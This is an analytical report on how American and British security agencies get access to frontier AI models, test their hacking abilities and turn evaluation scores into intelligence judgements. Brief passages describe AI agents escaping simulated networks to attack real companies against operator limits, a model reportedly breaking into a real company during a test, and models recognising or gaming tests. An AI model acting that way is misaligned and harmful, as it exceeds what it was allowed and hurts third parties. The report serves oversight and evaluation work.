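Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It deals mainly with the agencies' own use of AI, but it also gave the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the NSA Director, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review the methods before any publication. If two agencies use the same method, an analyst in one can interpret a score from the other without finding out how much computing time the model had.

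Those methods are largely for deciding whether a system is reliable enough for the government to use, whereas the order's benchmark measures how dangerous a model could be in anyone's hands. The same test run may produce evidence for both, but a model that is excellent at finding flaws may still be too erratic to use on a classified network.

The memorandum also told the Director of National Intelligence, NSA and two departments to form partnerships with willing companies through NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to protect American models from theft and malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the original's answers. They may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and running joint red-team exercises. NSA would learn about a model's abilities from these exercises, so the partnerships could become another channel for capability assessments,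 although the memorandum does not describe them as one.

The memorandum requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. The State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the Director's findings with allies. The memorandum also calls for exchanges of data and models that can work across separate secure networks, and for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

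The 120-day deadline fell on 3 October, and a classified annex was due a month earlier. No public document appears to confirm that the agencies met either deadline, which is unsurprising for the annex because it is classified.

CAISI has no role in any of this, and the memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary. National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden-era directive that the new memorandum replaced, had made CAISI's predecessor the government's main contact for developers who wanted to submit frontier models for voluntary testing.

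### The stop on CAISI's reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments (available in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The article's unnamed sources said the instruction came from officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and would last while the government implemented the order. They also said the White House had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Her statement praised Cairncross and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy.

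The same sources said CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. Taking down the announcement did not necessarily end the agreements, and in July two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its testing of frontier models was continuing as before. Agencies with access to CAISI's internal results may therefore have lost nothing, but outside researchers and companies defending their own networks lost a source of information.

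The stop was only partial. CAISI's public assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 uses results from late July. The centre also helped write guidance published in October and, in November, asked for comments on a draft. The most likely explanation is that the instruction applied mainly to American models, but officials have not published its terms. They may instead have made an exception for Kimi K3, or relaxed the rule before tightening it again.

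In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking in August about the missing reports. Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees might alter or suppress findings. Others thought a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre was in a poor position to resist because it had no permanent leader and the head of NIST was also running it.

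### The unpublished framework

An unnamed White House official said the voluntary framework was ready by its August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House also planned a meeting with the industry. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A day later, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were still discussing the next steps, so the framework may not yet have been in use.

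According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and had no plans to publish the details. By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for publication. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the framework but that the White House had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over it.

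Outsiders know about the framework's contents through leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. In that account, the framework covers closed models with capabilities that could threaten national security, and both the tests and the framework are classified. Developers host the model in a secure environment where several administration officials can use it, and the company limits its own employees' use during the 30-day review. This limit could mean stopping nearly all internal work on a finished model, which would be a heavy burden, or only that the company may not yet give the model to its whole staff. The second-hand summary doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

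Politico's sources, as relayed by Semafor, said that the review covers only the top products of American developers and exempts cheaper ones. Defense One reported that the White House had told major developers that it would leave out open-weight models.

Excluding open-weight models delays the agencies' tests but does not prevent them. NSA can download such a model on the day of release and test it on its own machines, without asking the developer or revealing the test. Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models, would probably not have volunteered theirs anyway. But if an American company released the weights of a model that could attack well-defended networks, NSA would get it at the same time as everyone else, and nobody could recall the copies.

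### Has any company submitted a model?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, CBS News reported on 10 September. According to the same article, companies do not have to disclose whether they took part or how their models performed. Altman's statement is good evidence that some review took place, because the government could easily contradict a false claim. It does not show who ran the tests, whether the testers used the classified benchmark, or whether the NSA Director designated Astra a covered frontier model.

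For other models, the evidence comes from the press. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report from September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies to let American authorities test their newest models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, before foreign partners saw them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If he was right, the government was routinely testing new frontier models by the autumn. He did not say whether it tested them under the new framework or the older CAISI agreements, so his remark does not prove that the framework was working.

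NSA wants more than the order offers. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that summer, according to Defense One. He described many conversations with frontier companies but did not name the companies or say whether any had given NSA an unreleased model. The order's scheme covers only models above the threshold, and only for a limited time, while Kosiba seemed to want lasting use of all commercial models.

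Defense One points out that "access" could mean that NSA uses a model through a service the company controls, runs a copy inside a government system, or receives it for security tests on classified networks. These arrangements differ in what they allow NSA to learn. If staff typed the tasks of a classified benchmark into an ordinary commercial service, the tasks would leave the government's control and the company might be able to read them. Running a copy on a government system avoids this, but the developer must trust the government with the model, its most valuable property.

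Access can also end suddenly. Parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export dispute, although NSA had no objection to the model.

### Reports of incidents

Another channel opened on 16 October, for reports of what models do when something goes wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, the ninth of which is "Notify Government".

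The document's central term is "SI control incident", an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. One example would be a test agent that leaves its simulated network and attacks a real company on its own initiative. If a hacker tricks the agent into the attack with a hidden instruction, the event does not count, because an adversary instructed it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

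A company that has an incident should first make any reports the law already requires, for example to CISA or the police. It may then share more about the incident or near-miss with CAISI and NSA's security centre for AI. According to the National Law Review, these voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it broke into. Under the practices, companies should also keep the evidence, including the model's weights and records of its reasoning and of the actions that safeguards blocked.

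These reports could give intelligence agencies evidence that ordinary tests do not. The ranges described earlier have no human defenders, but an agent that escapes into a real network may meet some, and its records would show whether it got past them. The reports will be a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, because they include only those that a company noticed and chose to share. A company with good monitoring might therefore report more near-misses than a careless one.

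Lawyers may also discourage reporting. The National Law Review notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which can keep an internal investigation out of court, and advises companies to plan for this. It is not publicly known whether any company has sent a report under the October practices.

### The Super Intelligence Force and a bill for compulsory review

By early November the White House had confirmed that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton. It has not explained how test results will reach the group. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton can already obtain classified findings from the agencies he oversees, so he may not need a new channel. The White House office now hearing informally from CAISI may be his task force, but the Associated Press's account does not confirm this.

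Some members of Congress want to replace voluntary access with a legal duty. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial changes, and to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. NSA's reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking.

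NSA would have 30 days for the review and could get 30 more. The developer would then generally have to follow NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its own deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from an indefinite review but could allow a dangerous model to be released when NSA is short of staff. Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms cannot do the reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. In mid-November the bill was before two House committees, so the order's voluntary scheme remained in force.

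### The British channel

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent and has usually tested models before their public release. Its documented link to the intelligence services is through NCSC. NCSC helped design Zero Energy and evidently had the results by the time they were published, because one of its senior officials commented on them.

Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, and that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Such people know whom to call when a result is alarming. These personal connections may explain part of the institute's apparent influence in government, but they are not a procedure for sharing results. It is not publicly known whether the institute gives GCHQ full records of its tests, whether GCHQ can ask for a particular test, or whether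 GCHQ's intelligence staff see everything that NCSC sees.

UK AISI's access to new models became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before the launch on 1 September. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House wanted to test Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models before the British saw them. Anthropic and OpenAI had not answered ITPro's request for confirmation when ITPro published its article.

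The reported request would delay British testing but would not necessarily prevent it. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so OpenAI, at least, was still cooperating. But if the institute receives a model only days before launch, NCSC has less time to warn British companies about what attackers will soon be able to do.

British officials might instead get the American results. CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, and GCHQ has a much older partnership with NSA. NSA could share a classified assessment with GCHQ without UK AISI seeing it. Whether it has done so is not public.

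## What intelligence analysts need from evaluators

When analysts write about a test report, they must follow rules on how to describe their evidence and express doubt. These rules predate the testing of AI models for hacking. No public rule requires evaluators to provide the details analysts need to comply, so a sound test can still produce a report that analysts can hardly use.

### The American standards

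The main American rule book is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies to all US intelligence agencies. It replaced a 2007 version that followed the agencies' badly mistaken October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The estimate also used terms of confidence without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University, which teaches American intelligence officers. Partly in response, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly.

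The directive sets five broad standards. Analysts have to be objective, keep political preferences out of their judgements, deliver in time for readers to act, use all available sources, and follow nine "tradecraft standards". These nine require them to:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods;
- explain the uncertainty in their main judgements;
- keep information separate from assumptions and judgements;
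- assess plausible alternatives;
- address what matters to the reader, including the implications;
- put the main message first and argue for it clearly;
- explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones on the same subject;
- make the most accurate judgement they can, even when it is difficult;
- use charts, maps and other visual material where it helps.

Sometimes a whole argument depends on one assumption. If an analyst concludes from a test that a model could shut down a port, that conclusion may hold only if the port's network is as badly defended as the simulated one. ODNI requires the analyst to state such an assumption explicitly and explain what follows if it is wrong. The analyst should also name indicators, which are signs that would change the judgement if detected.

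Analysts are not allowed to avoid a hard judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An evaluator can report only that the model finished 3 of 10 attempts, but an analyst whose reader asks about real networks has to answer that question.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is. Analytic confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood estimate are. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also say there is a "roughly even chance" that a secret foreign model can break into a bank, but with low confidence, because there is almost no evidence.

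ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader who sees "high confidence that an attack is likely" may conclude that the attack is almost certain.

ODNI ties each permitted likelihood phrase to a range of percentages. British analysts have a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Some of its ranges, as given in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), differ from the American ones.

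| US range | US terms | UK range | UK terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote | Above 0 to about 5% | Remote chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | About 10–20% | Highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable | About 25–35% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | About 40% to under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% | Likely, probable |
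| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable | About 80–90% | Highly likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain |

A probability of 42 per cent is "unlikely" on the American intelligence scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so an American and a British analyst could read the same test report, agree on the odds and still appear to disagree. The British scale also leaves gaps between its ranges and has no term for 50 per cent.

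The scales exist because readers understand vague words differently. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, discussed the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability*, using an old estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. He thought the drafters had a duty to decide how likely the attack was, then choose wording that conveyed exactly that judgement.

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on numerical data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. AI tests do produce numbers, but a test score is a success rate per attempt under the conditions of the test, whereas a likelihood in an intelligence report concerns an event in the world. If a model finishes 30 per cent of its attempts, the table puts that figure in the American range for "unlikely", but it would be wrong to write that the model is unlikely to take over the network,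 because an attacker can try again.

British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the information behind it, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. AI systems' hacking abilities change so quickly that even a careful test may support only moderate confidence in a judgement about next year.

In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA (2025) also asks for judgements that events could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. An analyst could meet this standard by writing "By June 2027, a model that anyone can download is likely to finish 'The Last Ones' in at least half its attempts", but not by writing "AI poses a growing threat to company networks", which has no probability or timeframe.

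### How analysts cite a test

A companion directive, ICD 206, governs how American analysts cite their evidence. It dates from 22 January 2015, according to a Federation of American Scientists list, and applies to the types of product each agency designates. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to identify each source in a numbered endnote, clearly enough for a reader to find it, and to cite the most original source available.

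Analysts also write a source descriptor, a short account of what makes a source more or less credible. It may cover the source's access to the information, expertise, motives and possible bias, and how old the information is. ODNI strongly encourages a further statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

The standard endnote includes details such as the originator, title and date, but not a model's version or test settings. Under ICD 206, agencies can ask for guidance on new types of source that do not fit, and a model test could be one. ExecutiveGov reported that a newer standard from December 2024 covers citations of public and commercial information, including AI-backed services. It appears to concern information that analysts obtain with the help of AI, rather than tests of AI.

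### What an evaluation report would have to contain

ODNI and PHIA wrote their rules for analysts, and neither has published equivalent rules for AI evaluators. Anyone who wants such rules has to infer them from the analysts' obligations.

| Published rule for analysts | What the evaluator would have to supply (inferred) |
|---|---|
| Describe the source and its method | Exact model version, state of the safeguards, tools, prompts and token budget |
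| Explain the uncertainty | Number of runs, the result of each, and how far they varied |
| Address what matters to the reader | Human baseline, cost per success, and which actors could reproduce the result |
| Separate information from assumptions | What the test could not show |
| Assess alternatives | Other explanations for the score, and the checks made for them |
| Explain changes in judgement | Results for earlier models under the same settings |
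| Name indicators and any time horizon | Findings that would change the result, and an expiry date |

Analysts need to know which checkpoint was tested, because one product name can cover versions with quite different results. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attempts at "The Last Ones" as an earlier one, and UK AISI pointed out that large jumps in ability do not always come with a new release.

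Test results can also depend on which company runs the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that two companies may offer the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one runs a compressed version. The network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, and to state whether safeguards were on and why. Its advice mainly covers question sets that software can mark. It leaves tests of AI agents that hack, trials of how much a model helps people perform tasks, and the interpretation of results to others, so it gives analysts less help with the tests that matter most to them.

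The network also describes a common mistake in elicitation, adjusting the prompts and tools on the same tasks that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for adjustment and keeping the rest unseen until the end. This works for a set of 96 puzzles, but a cyber range is a single long task, so there is nothing to hold back. The evaluator can at least report how many settings it tried on that range before the scored runs.

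Analysts need evaluators to report where each run stopped, because an average doesn't show this. AISI reported that the first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged roughly 18, not far above the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. If most of the seven stopped at the same obstacle, a small improvement could turn them into successes, but progress would probably be slower if they stopped in seven different places.

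NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions or misstate the uncertainty. For example, an uncertainty interval may not account for how scores could vary with the choice of tasks.

Human baselines need the same care as scores. The 20-hour estimate for "The Last Ones" does not include how often an expert would fail. Cost per success is easier to supply, since it is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. UK AISI gave a figure of $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6. At that price, if three out of ten attempts succeed, each success costs about $283.

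The evaluator cannot know what a particular foreign group has, but it can describe what anyone would need to repeat the result, for example unrestricted access to the model, a few hundred dollars and two days' work by an experienced engineer. Developers' own risk policies are a poor guide here. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that these policies mostly focus on whether a model helps people with little skill, and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded attackers. Those attackers are often an intelligence agency's main concern, because they include the hacking units of foreign states.

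Analysts also need to know whether cheating, leaked answers, refusals or faulty tools could explain a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting any case where a model mentions being tested, but adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators therefore have to state which explanations they checked for, how they checked, and which they could not rule out.

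Evaluators should give positive and negative findings different expiry dates. If a model has genuinely taken over a simulated network once, that version remains capable of it. A finding that a model cannot do something may hold only until someone tests it with a larger token budget or better tools. UK AISI found that the first Mythos checkpoint was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so even its successes are only a lower bound on its ability.

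### The evaluator as a source

Analysts ask what a human source was in a position to see, whether he has been right before, and what he gains if they believe him. They can ask the same questions about an evaluator.

Developers have the best access to their own models. They can test unfinished versions, search the training data for leaked test answers and repeat a test hundreds of times. But they also have a stake in the results, which can favor either a high or a low score. A finding of dangerous skill shows that the model is powerful but may bring restrictions on sales, while a low score may reassure officials but disappoint customers.

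When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI reported that sceptics argued the company was exaggerating. A claim can be true even if the developer has a motive to exaggerate. Analysts can give more weight to claims that outsiders can check, such as a specific flaw that the software's maker has confirmed and fixed, and to statements that go against the developer's interests, such as an admission that its model broke into a real company during a test.

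Developers also define their own risk levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI's "High" level in January 2026 covered a model that could automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws. Microsoft's "High" meant a model that gave someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. An analyst who reports that two models are both "High" may be equating quite different findings. The agencies standardised their probability words to prevent this kind of confusion, but developers' risk levels have no common scale.

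Industry sources lean in different directions. Meserole (2026), who directs the developer-funded Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the latest models' hacking skills continued a long trend rather than making a sudden jump. He relied partly on a forecast that the best models would score 87 per cent on a software engineering test by early 2026. Several leading models scored around 80 per cent, and Anthropic reported 93 per cent for Mythos. By then UK AISI had placed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above its own trends for hacking. The tests differ, so both accounts may be right, but a forecast about software engineering is weak evidence about hacking.

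Meserole also told the subcommittee that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a public set of hacking puzzles. His footnote cites Anthropic's system card, so an analyst who cited both the testimony and the card would be counting one source twice. ICD 206's preference for the most original source helps prevent this error.

Government evaluators have no model to sell and can run the same tests on rival companies' models. But they usually depend on developers for access, so they have a reason not to offend those companies. Governments also have their own interests. NSA wants to use the models it assesses, and White House officials reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing. UK AISI has the most useful public track record, partly because some of its mistakes are visible, such as its prediction about Zero Energy. NSA may have a better record, but only people with clearances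 can check.

Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. Some clients of the testing company Irregular are developers with a stake in its results. Epoch AI had less to gain from its review of Mythos, but it had to rely on public evidence that others had produced. Any evaluator can make itself easier to trust through preregistration, which means deciding on its experiments and drafting its report before it receives the model. This makes it harder to leave out an awkward result or choose a question afterward to fit the findings.

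A judgement has the strongest support when evaluators with different interests reach it using different tests. CAISI and UK AISI have both used the same cyber range, "The Last Ones", so agreement between them is good evidence of how a model performs there but little evidence that the range resembles a real network.

### Writing up 3 completions in 10

Suppose that an American analyst in late April 2026 has UK AISI's result for the first Mythos checkpoint, and that an official wants to know whether the model could take over a company's network. A bad answer might read:

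> Mythos Preview has a 30 per cent chance of taking over a company network. We have high confidence that hostile states will likely use it against critical infrastructure.

The first sentence presents a success rate on one simulated network as a forecast about companies in general. The claim about hostile states combines a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, which ODNI forbids. The test also provides no evidence about hostile states. The claim has no timeframe, so it is hard to say what would prove it wrong.

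A better answer can start with what would happen on the same simulated network. Suppose that before the test every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally plausible. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, the probability of at least one success in ten more is:

1 − (11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (21 × 20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.94

The fraction is the probability that all ten new attempts fail, averaged over the success rates that are still plausible after the test. On the American scale, another success on this network would be "very likely". Real networks may not have the weaknesses that the builders planted in the simulation, so the analyst might come down one step, to "likely". No formula gives the size of that reduction. The analyst could then write:

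> We judge that the version of Claude Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in April 2026 can likely take over a small, weakly defended company network within ten attempts if its user already has access to that network. We have low confidence because this judgement rests mainly on one simulation, in which the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. We assume that real networks of this kind have similar weaknesses, that nobody responds to alarms, and that safeguards do not block the model. If defenders do respond, the model will succeed less often. The simulation may have been unusually easy because its builders planted a complete route through it. We would be more confident if the model succeeded on a network designed by another evaluator, and we would lower our estimate if logs showed that it exploited a mistake in the simulation. The judgement does not cover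 well-defended networks or any group's intention to attack. It holds until 31 July 2026 or until a newer version appears.

An analyst can call something "likely" with "low confidence". Here the analyst thinks the model could probably do it but warns that the evidence is so thin that one more test could change the answer. Another analyst could defend "moderate" confidence, since UK AISI is a competent evaluator with direct access to the model, and the model had also done well on expert-level puzzles.

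The assumption about safeguards is necessary because UK AISI does not state in its public account of these runs whether any safeguards were active. One more line in that account would have made this clear. The expiry date would also soon have been useful, because in May UK AISI published the better result for the later checkpoint.

### Timing, clearances, logs and questions

ODNI requires analysts to deliver in time for readers to act, but it cannot impose a timetable on evaluators. Findings about a model with dangerous skills are most useful before its release, while defenders can still prepare. An evaluator could send a one-page finding after the first successful run and the full report later. ICD 206 similarly allows analysts in a crisis to issue a product without complete sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days.

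Analysts and evaluators' staff would probably both need security clearances, although no public document seems to require this of evaluators in general. An evaluator without cleared staff cannot learn which systems or foreign groups worry the agency, and may test the wrong thing. Analysts could also reveal secrets to uncleared staff just by asking questions. For example, if an analyst asks whether a model can attack a particular make of pump controller, an outsider may guess that the agency has intelligence about a plan to do so.

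Developers also have secrets to protect. Meserole asked for clear guidance on how agencies treat sensitive information that companies volunteer, including when it could become public. Without that guidance, a company's lawyers may advise it to share only what is already in the system card.

Logs, the records of what the model did in each run, let analysts check an evaluator's conclusions. They can show whether a failed run ended in a refusal, a broken tool or a real lack of skill. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for releasing logs by default, with controls on who may read them. To address concerns about trade secrets, privacy and leaked test answers, it proposes removing identifying details and giving only independent evaluators access. An intelligence agency could receive logs on the same terms.

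A log is hard to understand without an account of the test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI, explains that readers first have to understand how the task awards points, how the evaluator set up the model and its tools, and what instructions the model received. Logs may also be far too long for anyone to read in full, since ten attempts on "The Last Ones" can use a billion tokens in total. Evaluators can have another model search the logs for refusals or cheating, and the International Network advises checking a sample of that model's findings against human readings. The agency would need to see that comparison before relying on the search.

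ICD 206 also requires an agency to preserve a record for at least a year when an analyst relies on something that may disappear, such as a briefing or a web page. If a product has a stated time horizon, the agency keeps the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Evaluators would do well to keep their logs at least as long.

A common format would save analysts from searching every report for the token budget. In January 2026 CAISI published draft practices for automated benchmarks, which include a section on reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff. It lists procurement specialists and business managers among the readers of evaluation reports, but not intelligence analysts. The standard testing methods that the June memorandum ordered might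 fill this gap, if the agencies have finished them.

An analyst may have questions that even a well-formatted report doesn't answer, such as whether a model failed because its tools broke, or what would happen with twice the budget. The agency therefore needs a named contact who can check the logs and, where possible, rerun the test. The evaluator should report every rerun, because an analyst who keeps asking for reruns will eventually get an unusual result. Meserole also urged that channels between companies and government carry a few meaningful findings instead of large amounts of data, which is sensible for alerts. But analysts need the full record behind an alert to get follow-up questions answered, and if the model is closed, they need to ask before the developer withdraws the tested version.

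## From a test result to a judgement about threats

A test report describes what a model did under an evaluator's conditions, whereas a threat judgement predicts what somebody will do with the model. An analyst who reads that a model can break into a small company's network and concludes that criminals will use it to do so has skipped several steps, any of which could fail.

States often have capabilities they do not use. In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China could compromise American infrastructure, both for espionage and for advantage in a conflict. It also assessed that Chinese leaders did not then plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. If no conflict comes, the United States may never see China use some of these capabilities.

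### Four questions about an actor

To judge a threat from a test result, an analyst has to consider a particular actor, such as a criminal group or a foreign military unit. The analyst asks whether the actor can obtain the capability and would use it, whether the attack would work against real defences, and whether the result would be worse than what the actor could already do.

Whether a group can misuse a model depends heavily on how the developer distributes it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but to misuse a closed one a group has to get round the safeguards, borrow or steal a trusted customer's access, or steal the model itself. These obstacles are sometimes low. In 2025 hackers sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude to automate most of an operation, as IAPS notes, so a hostile government does not need a good model of its own.

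Analysts can't tell from a test whether a group wants to use a model. The group may prefer methods it knows, fear that the developer is watching its account, or have no reason to attack now. Analysts learn about intentions from intercepted messages, human sources and past behaviour. Some actors have the intention but lack the ability. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged that Iran persistently intends to attack American networks, but noted that it had struggled to respond to Israeli cyber attacks during the 12-day war of 2025.

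Test results are most relevant to the third question. The best-known simulated networks have no human defenders, so the analyst has to adjust the score and mostly has to guess by how much.

Answering the last question requires a baseline, which can already be high. North Korean hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the prepared testimony of Gabbard (2026), who was then Director of National Intelligence. The annual assessment's account of North Korean hacking covers IT workers who get jobs at foreign companies with false credentials, but not AI. A model might add little to the total if it only helped these hackers write more convincing emails, but a great deal if it found new flaws in the software of cryptocurrency exchanges.

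### Multiplying the first three answers

Analysts can express each of the first three answers as a probability. Take a criminal group that might use a model to break into a regional bank within the next year. An analyst puts the chance that it obtains a good enough model at 0.8, the chance that it would then use the model against a bank at 0.5, and the chance that such an attack would work at 0.6. These numbers are invented. The chance that all three things happen is:

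0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A story in which every step sounds plausible can still be improbable as a whole. Analysts also have to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.6, for example, is the success rate of a group that has already obtained the model and chosen to attack a bank, and such a group is probably more competent than average.

Nobody knows such numbers to one decimal place. If the analyst instead gives ranges of 0.6 to 0.95, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, the product runs from about 0.07 to 0.53. The product reaches either extreme only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If every value in each range is equally plausible and the errors are unrelated, about two-thirds of the possible products fall between 0.16 and 0.31. But the errors may well be related, because an analyst who overrates the group's skill will probably set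 all three numbers too high.

On the American scale of likelihood terms, 0.24 is "unlikely", 0.07 is "very unlikely" and 0.53 is a "roughly even chance". On the British scale, 0.24 is close enough to 25 per cent to count as "unlikely", while 7 and 53 per cent fall in the gaps between terms. The word for the middle figure is therefore not enough. The analyst also has to convey how weak the evidence is and which step is the most doubtful:

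> We judge that the group is unlikely to break into a regional bank with the help of an AI model in the next 12 months. We have low confidence because we know little about whether the group wants to attack banks. If we learned that it had decided to attack one, we would raise our estimate to a roughly even chance.

The last sentence comes from replacing 0.5 with 1, which gives 0.48. A better test would not help this analyst as much. Even if evaluators could show that the attack would work exactly 60 per cent of the time, the product would still range from about 0.11 to 0.40. One intercepted message about the group's plans might help more than another month of testing.

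An official may not care which group attacks. If five similar groups each had a 0.24 chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 0.75, so the same evidence would support a judgement of "likely". The true figure is probably lower because one good patch could stop all five, but analysts still have to state whether the judgement concerns one group or any group.

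Answering the fourth question requires subtracting the group's success rate without the model from its success rate with it. If the group would attack in the same cases without the model and would succeed half the time with its existing tools, the model raises its success rate by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The added risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the group would succeed one time in ten without the model, the increase is 0.5 and the added risk is 0.20. An official deciding whether to restrict the model needs the added risk, while one setting a budget for bank security needs the total risk from every kind of attack.

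### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December. That put it roughly four months behind in hacking and six months behind in general ability. An analyst who applied the general gap to hacking would have overestimated defenders' time to prepare by about two months.

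These comparisons use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, the higher-scoring one should solve about 91 per cent of them. The method lets CAISI compare models that have not taken all the same tests, but a single ability score can hide differences between skills. For example, Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2, but GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a set of 285 capture-the-flag puzzles.

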